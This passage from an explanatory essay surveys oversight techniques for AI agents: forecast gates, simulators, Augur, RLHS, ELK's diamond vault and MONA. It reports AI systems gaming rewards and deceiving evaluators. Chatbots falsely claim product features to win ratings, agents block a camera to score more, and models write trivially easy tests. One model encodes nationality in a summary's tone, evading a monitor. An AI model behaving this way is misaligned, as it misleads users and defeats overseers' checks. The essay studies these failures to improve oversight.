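If recall fell to 30 per cent at a longer horizon, missed harms would rise from four to seven, but accuracy would drop only from 94.65 to 94.35 per cent. A model's accuracy can therefore look stable while its forecasts become much less useful, so comparing overall accuracy with a break-even reliability isn't enough.

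Reducing false alarms would make the warnings more believable. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, an overseer would see about five false warnings and six true ones, and would have good reason to read each of them. The same four harmful actions would still pass, so the overseer shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as approval.

### Why inverted forecasts scored well on safety

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts used by the gate to test whether agents were using the information in them. In one version they reversed the risk judgement, so the gate blocked actions that the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated dangerous. The dry-run column comes from a separate test, in which the gate used dry runs instead of forecasts. Each cell again gives the safety score followed by task completion.

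| Agent | Normal forecast | Inverted forecast | Dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 when the forecasts were deliberately inverted, but its task completion fell to 13.7. This is probably because most of an agent's actions are harmless. Inverted forecasts block these actions, which normal forecasts would allow, so the agent keeps proposing alternatives until it runs out of attempts. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so it loses few points from the safety score, which subtracts penalties for violations.

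Of the 1,000 actions, the inverted gate would block about 945 and allow about 55, including all six harmful actions that the normal gate would have caught. Its individual decisions are very poor, but many of the harmful actions would never come up, because an agent that can't open the customer list can't go on to send it to someone.

Another version kept the risk judgement but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contained folders and documents. Qwen's safety rose by 3.5 points, but its completion fell by 10.5. GLM showed the same pattern, while Gemini did worse on both measures. The gate seems to have made Qwen and GLM safer even without a meaningful explanation. The explanation still helped them finish the work, presumably because it showed what to fix.

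A study of human overseers could mislead in the same way. If people refused more actions whenever a preview appeared, they would stop more harmful ones even if the preview contained nonsense. Researchers could check whether people were using the content by comparing real previews with irrelevant ones and counting refusals of harmless actions.

### Dry runs as evidence

In Zhao and colleagues' dry runs, the system tried each proposed action in a copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. If the agent tried to publish a draft containing personal details, the disclosure would show up in the copy before anyone outside could read the draft.

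Gemini's safety score was 10 points higher with the dry run than with a model's forecast, and it completed no less work. Qwen and GLM were no safer with the dry run than with the forecast. All three agents still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute these to the difference between verifying one action and keeping the whole task safe, since the agent's later decisions may not respect what the dry run showed. A check also covers only the rules it has a test for. Copying customer records into a private folder might pass, and the danger would appear only when the agent later shared the folder.

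Even a perfect simulator can fail to help an agent that can't use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models a simulator for four tasks, including crossing a grid without falling and pushing boxes into place. The simulator was an exact copy of each task's environment, so an agent could try a move there before making it for real.

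Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some tasks were exceptions, such as crossing the grid, where GPT-5's success rose from 77 to 89 per cent. Llama-4-Maverick tried the simulator in nearly every task, and GPT-5 tried it in about a fifth of them. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance in every task.

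Agents requested simulations without a clear purpose, misread the results or kept making new plans without making progress. Those that used the simulator most tended to do worst, though this may be partly because they used it more when already stuck. Many also used it to confirm a single idea. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating and comparing several possibilities, which is close to what He and Lim propose for people.

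They also tested visual questions, using a video model to generate imagined scenes. These simulations were less reliable, and access to them barely changed average accuracy. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents that had tutorials to follow.

A person might use a dry run better than these agents did. An overseer who sees the invoicing program fail in a copy can stop the deletion without knowing how to plan the agent's next ten steps. But the results are a reason not to assume that an accurate preview will lead to a better decision.

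### Augur's test with and without a simulation

Some effects depend on how people react, which no copy of a computer system can reproduce. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) tested whether simulating those reactions helps AI models judge product and policy changes. Their system, Augur, reads documents about a proposed change, creates fictional people the change might affect and simulates their discussion. It then recommends shipping the change, revising it, delaying it, limiting it to certain groups or adding safeguards.

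The test used 50 real changes with known outcomes, ten for each recommendation, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Four AI models first judged each change from its title alone, then from the title and the simulated reaction. Before running the test, Khedar and colleagues decided that the simulation would count as helpful if it raised average accuracy by at least 6 percentage points and, for most of the models, corrected more answers than it made wrong.

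| Model reading the simulation | Title alone | With simulation | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | −2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | +10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | +2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | +1 |

Three of the four models improved, and the average gain was 5.5 points. This was below the preset threshold of 6 points, so Khedar and colleagues reported that the simulation had not passed the test. The models gave 11 more correct answers out of 200, and a twelfth would have met the threshold.

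Ten of those 11 came from GPT-5.2. Khedar and colleagues suggest that simulations help most when a model can't work out the answer from the title. But Qwen and Gemma also did poorly with the title alone, and they gained little from simulations. Results also varied between sessions. Opus scored 80 per cent in this run and 68 per cent in an earlier one under nominally the same conditions.

The comparison has another weakness. Augur built its fictional people from the documents about the change, so the simulation could include facts missing from the title. Some of the gain may have come from those facts rather than the predicted reactions. Giving both groups the full documents would separate the two explanations.

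For 16 of the changes, AI judges compared the simulated reactions with what the public had said and found that the simulations included 67 to 90 per cent of the real concerns (their recall). Khedar and colleagues did not measure how many of the simulated concerns were false, so an overseer could receive a list that included most of the real problems but also many that would never happen.

Running the complete system showed that it warned too often. In its three configurations, Augur recommended adding safeguards in 62 to 80 per cent of cases, although that was the right answer in only 20 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 14 to 40 per cent. A company that followed this advice would add safeguards to many changes that it could have shipped without them.

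## Simulated outcomes in training, and forecasts that can mislead the evaluator

SafePred and Augur forecast the results of a decision that somebody is about to make. Developers can also use forecasts during training, by showing an evaluator the simulated result of an answer before the evaluator rates it. This can stop a model from learning to please people with false promises. But training rewards whatever gets the best rating, so it may favour answers whose bad results look good in the simulation.

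### Rating an answer too early

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers usually fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices. If it gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, it puts the probability that a person prefers the first at:

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developers then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with code that either runs or doesn't, but not when an answer's value depends on what happens weeks later.

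In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The listings available to the chatbot show that the $1,860 and $1,438 sets have 8K, but give no resolution for the $1,010 set. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommends the $1,010 set and states that it has 8K, and the customer buys it. A customer who rates the conversation at that point thinks they have found a bargain. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the television meets them.

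Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Machine Bullshit*, using a small model, Llama-3-8B. Training on immediate satisfaction made the model more likely to claim that a product had the desired feature. The share of cases in which it did so rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when it had no information about the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when it had been told the feature was missing. The training seems to have weakened the link between the model's statements and its internal estimates of the facts more than it damaged the estimates themselves.

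### Deciding first and rating afterwards

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, adds two steps before the evaluator rates the chatbot. After the conversation, the user decides what to do, and a world model then simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have the right resolution. The rest of the training can stay the same.

In simplified notation, let x be the chatbot's answer, d(x) the user's decision after reading it, and s the relevant facts, such as the television's real resolution. U(s, d) is how good the decision is for the user if those are the facts. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value:

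F(x) = Σ b(s | x) · U(s, d(x))

Here b(s | x) is the probability that the user gives to s after reading the answer. A rating after the simulation reflects the hindsight value:

H(x) = Σ p(s) · U(s, d(x))

The world model forecasts the probability p(s) without taking the answer as input. The answer still affects the user's decision but can't change the simulated facts.

Suppose there is only one television, and its listing doesn't give the resolution. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A user who hears that the television has 8K is 95 per cent sure that it does, while the world model gives a 30 per cent probability that it does.

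| Chatbot's answer | User's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | Buy | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| "The listing doesn't give the resolution" | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

The false claim gets higher immediate ratings, and a more persuasive version would score even higher. If that version made the user 99 per cent sure, the foresight value would rise to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.40.

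This is why an imperfect simulator can still help. If the real probability of 8K is 10 per cent, the world model's estimate of 30 per cent is three times too high, but the honest answer still ranks first, as it would with any estimate below 50 per cent. Withholding the answer from the simulator doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, however. If the simulator put the probability at 60 per cent, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.20, and training would reward that claim.

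The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, the comparison between two ways of answering can be wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This limit assumes the evaluator sees what really happens during those steps, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulation.

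### What the chatbots learned

Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and compared the chatbots' service. Each task had 11,000 comparisons.

The utility score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying the $1,860 television when the $1,438 one also met the requirement therefore scored 0.77. The table shows the shopping results for one training method with Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

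| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had almost perfect ratings and did the most harm. The small model simulated results less accurately than the large one, but it still produced a chatbot that helped customers on average. This supports the argument about imperfect simulators, at least for shopping, where the result depends on a few facts in a product table. Forecasts of an agent's later actions have been much less reliable.

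The effects extended beyond shopping. On tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of products with hidden features. They asked one of the models about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

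| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. People's first ratings correlated with their actual utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, so satisfied customers tended to have made good purchases, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

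Treating all 200 people as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.38 to 0.80 for the difference in utility. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten chatbot replies, and 20 people shared each scenario. The result is strong evidence about these conversations but weaker evidence about shopping advice in general.

The study also tested people on the finished chatbots, not on simulated outcomes. Participants learned the true facts about their purchases, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a forecast. In training, the evaluator was always an AI model. To check that it was a fair substitute for human evaluators, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten further scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 69 per cent.

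Later work has not filled these gaps. The conference version, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers the same three advice tasks, and *Machine Bullshit*, from the same group, uses the same trained models. No independent test of hindsight simulation seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so its effect on current models, or on agents that act on their own, is unknown. Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward results such as reduced regret and progress towards a person's goals, but note that these arrive late and are hard to observe.

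### How an answer can still influence its rating

Hindsight simulation depends on the chatbot's answer not influencing the forecast. Letting the simulator read the conversation is the simplest way to break this condition. If the chatbot has written "this television has 8K", a language model that reads the sentence may simulate a television with 8K. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt, so that the simulator receives the customer's decision but not the chatbot's claims.

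Even then, the chatbot and the simulator can share a mistake, such as treating every TV from one manufacturer as 8K. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, but nobody corrects the error.

The chatbot's answer also affects what the customer buys, and therefore which forecast the evaluator sees. If the simulator overrates expensive televisions, the chatbot can improve its rating by steering customers towards them, without making any false claims.

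Simulated outcomes can also mislead evaluators by leaving out the alternatives. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both have them. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The simulated result covers only the chosen product, so the customer finds that the racks adjust but never learns that they could have saved $180. A consequence preview that covers only the proposed action has the same gap. He and Lim's proposal to show several futures could help fill it.

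The condition is harder to meet for AI agents, because an agent can change the records that the forecast starts from. Suppose an agent deletes old access logs to save space and then asks to delete `exports-old`. A forecaster that consults the logs will find no record of programs reading the folder. The agent may not have intended this, just as Grigorev's agent may not have intended to mislead anyone when it replaced the state file.

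### The diamond in the vault

A forecast can mislead an evaluator even when every part of it is accurate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so the system works as follows:

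1. A prediction model receives the camera's view of the room and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions.
3. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
4. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best judgement.

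Some action sequences keep thieves out. Others let a thief take the diamond but leave a convincing fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video looks the same in all these cases, and it is correct, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond.

This risk is larger because the system searches for the plan with the best-looking video. A plan picked at random would be unlikely to end with a picture in front of the camera. Suppose the best honest plan stops a skilled thief 95 per cent of the time, so the video has a 5 per cent chance of showing an empty pedestal. With a picture in front of the camera, the video shows a diamond whatever the thief does, so the search prefers the picture. A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, an online discussion of the proposal, explains that, in general, controlling an observation is easier than controlling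 everything else about the world.

Ordinary forecasting errors add to the problem. Suppose a search compares 100 equally good plans, and each forecast of a plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast will overstate its plan's value by about 2.5 on average, or by about 3.2 if the search compares 1,000 plans. A wider search therefore makes the winning forecast less trustworthy, even if each forecast is as accurate as before.

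An accurate forecast on an overseer's approval screen can still mislead. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of failed invoices on a dashboard, and the agent proposes switching off the program that reports failures. An accurate preview of the dashboard would show no failed invoices even if invoices were still failing, so the overseer needs a preview of the invoices themselves.

The overseer also may not know how many versions of a proposal a system such as SafePred has already rejected. If the forecaster misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five harmful proposals has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9⁵). This is a pessimistic case, because revisions made in response to a good explanation should usually become safer, but it would still be useful for an approval screen to show the number of rejected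 attempts.

### Asking the prediction model what it left out

Christiano and colleagues recommend equipping the vault with many independent sensors, such as additional cameras, but they don't want to rely on them. A more capable system could find plans that fool all the sensors at once, and people would have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

The developers would rather question the prediction model. To predict that the camera will show a picture of a diamond, the model must somehow represent that somebody will put a picture there. The developers could add a "reporter", which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on simple cases where people know the answer.

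Two very different reporters would pass this training: a "direct translator", which reports what the prediction model has inferred, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would think after watching the video. If people label 1,000 simple training cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel ten of them, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. When a plan later fools people, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

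Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that separates the two reporters, and then for a way each method could fail:

- **Let a person operate the vault and label the result.** An operator who exploits a weakness in the camera knows about it, even if other people watching the video don't. But a reporter could learn to check for every trick that a person might think of, and still miss one that depends on physics nobody understands.
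- **Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding.** The operators could then create and label harder cases. But the prediction model may pick up facts from its training more cheaply than any assistant can discover and explain them, so people would stay behind.
- **Have people adopt the most accurate model of the world that a search can find.** That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people couldn't use it to answer the question.

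Others have proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" to every convincing video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would vary without being any more honest. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which is to look inside the prediction model for a difference between cases where the diamond stays in the vault and cases where it only appears to.

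These objections show that each method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case against it, because they want something that works for systems far more capable than people. The vault is a thought experiment, but researchers have since tested related methods on real models, for example by training a model to hide a secret and then trying to recover it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that one group recovered almost all the ability that models had been trained or told to conceal, but adds that researchers had measured these techniques on models not built to resist them.

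People can't directly reward correct answers about things they can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers can measure rain and temperature, but not whether the sun was shining. They therefore can't directly base their feedback on whether its answers about sunshine are true. An overseer who never sees the invoices is in a similar position when a preview shows them going out on time.

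### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Developers could also avoid systems that choose plans for their good predicted results even when people can't follow the plans. Christiano and colleagues doubt that developers would give up such systems if they worked better than the alternatives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method along these lines in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

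An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns to choose the action with the highest total of present and future rewards, where γ again makes later rewards count for less:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A MONA agent learns from only two quantities, the reward for the present step and an overseer's approval:

rₜ + Aₜ

The overseer gives the approval Aₜ by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing its outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

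One test of MONA resembles a small version of the vault. An agent moves around a grid with two boxes and gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for two points. Each step deducts 0.01 points. If pushing in one box takes five steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 15, ordinary training gives 0.95 points for the first route and 1.85 for the second, so the agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera loses 0.01 points and earns no later reward, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it.

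*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures taken from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, for a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With ideal approval, the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests that its bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA got less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by tests that neither model had seen.

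In another task, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and unfavourably for an English one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

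### When approval depends on simulated results

The loan task also provides evidence against hindsight. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and based the approval that rewarded the summary on that decision. The agent again learned to put the nationality into the tone of the summary, although it was still learning from one step at a time.

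Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a risk of hindsight feedback and discuss RLHS by name. RLHS also rewards an answer for the simulated result of someone else's decision. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep relying on the overseer's foresight and deal with flattery and false claims by other means.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the scores rewarded different things. In the shopping task, the utility score measured what the customer wanted, but the chatbot could distort the customer's expectations. Showing the result corrected this distortion. In the loan task, the score rewarded the use of nationality, so showing the result made things worse. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the result is a good measure of what people want, while MONA is most useful when the result is a poor measure of it.

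MONA can't prevent the false claim about the television, because the claim is a single step and an overseer who believes it will approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop harmful acts that earn a high reward in one step, and that an agent still benefits from making its action seem useful to the overseer. Letting the agent explain its action could make this worse. In the notation for RLHS, the approval is a foresight value, so it depends on b(s | x), which the agent can influence.

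MONA can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a mistake. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

Approval from an imperfect overseer may reduce performance much more. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with simple models that had learned to predict cheating and good behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Like the agents with inverted forecasts, it may have seemed safe mainly because it achieved so little. Heath ran most settings only once and used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training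 could improve performance or lead to cheating.

### How much people have to foresee

Each method leaves a different part of the forecasting to people. The last column uses the request to delete `exports-old`.

| Method | What the evaluator judges | What a person must foresee about the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | The answer or action | That invoices will fail tonight |
| Hindsight simulation | A simulated result | That the simulation should cover invoices and run until the end of the quarter |
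| Choosing plans by predicted appearance | A predicted observation | That a dashboard could look normal while invoices fail |
| MONA | One step, before its result | Whether deleting the folder will be useful, and what else it might affect |

Hindsight simulation is the easiest method for the rater, since recognising a failed invoice is easier than predicting one. But the simulation's designer has to decide in advance which results to show. MONA is the hardest for the evaluator, and it rules out any plan whose value the evaluator can't see.

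Farquhar and colleagues rank ways for the overseer to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. At the safe end, overseers ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. They could instead judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, or give the question to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Less safe options are to finish the task in a simulator and score the result, or to let the agent finish it there. The least safe is to score what really happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

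An accurate forecast can still leave out what the overseer needs to know. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without ever mentioning that the agent was using nationality. The overseer would then reward the signal without knowing it existed.

A consequence preview falls somewhere in the middle of this range, depending on how it is made. Its position matters little while an overseer uses the preview only to decide on one action. It matters more if the company later trains the agent on the overseer's approvals, because the agent then learns which actions produce previews that people accept. If the preview shows a dashboard, the agent could learn to keep problems off the dashboard. The company could reduce this risk by checking the real invoices for a random sample of approved actions and excluding any approval from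 the training data if its preview missed something.
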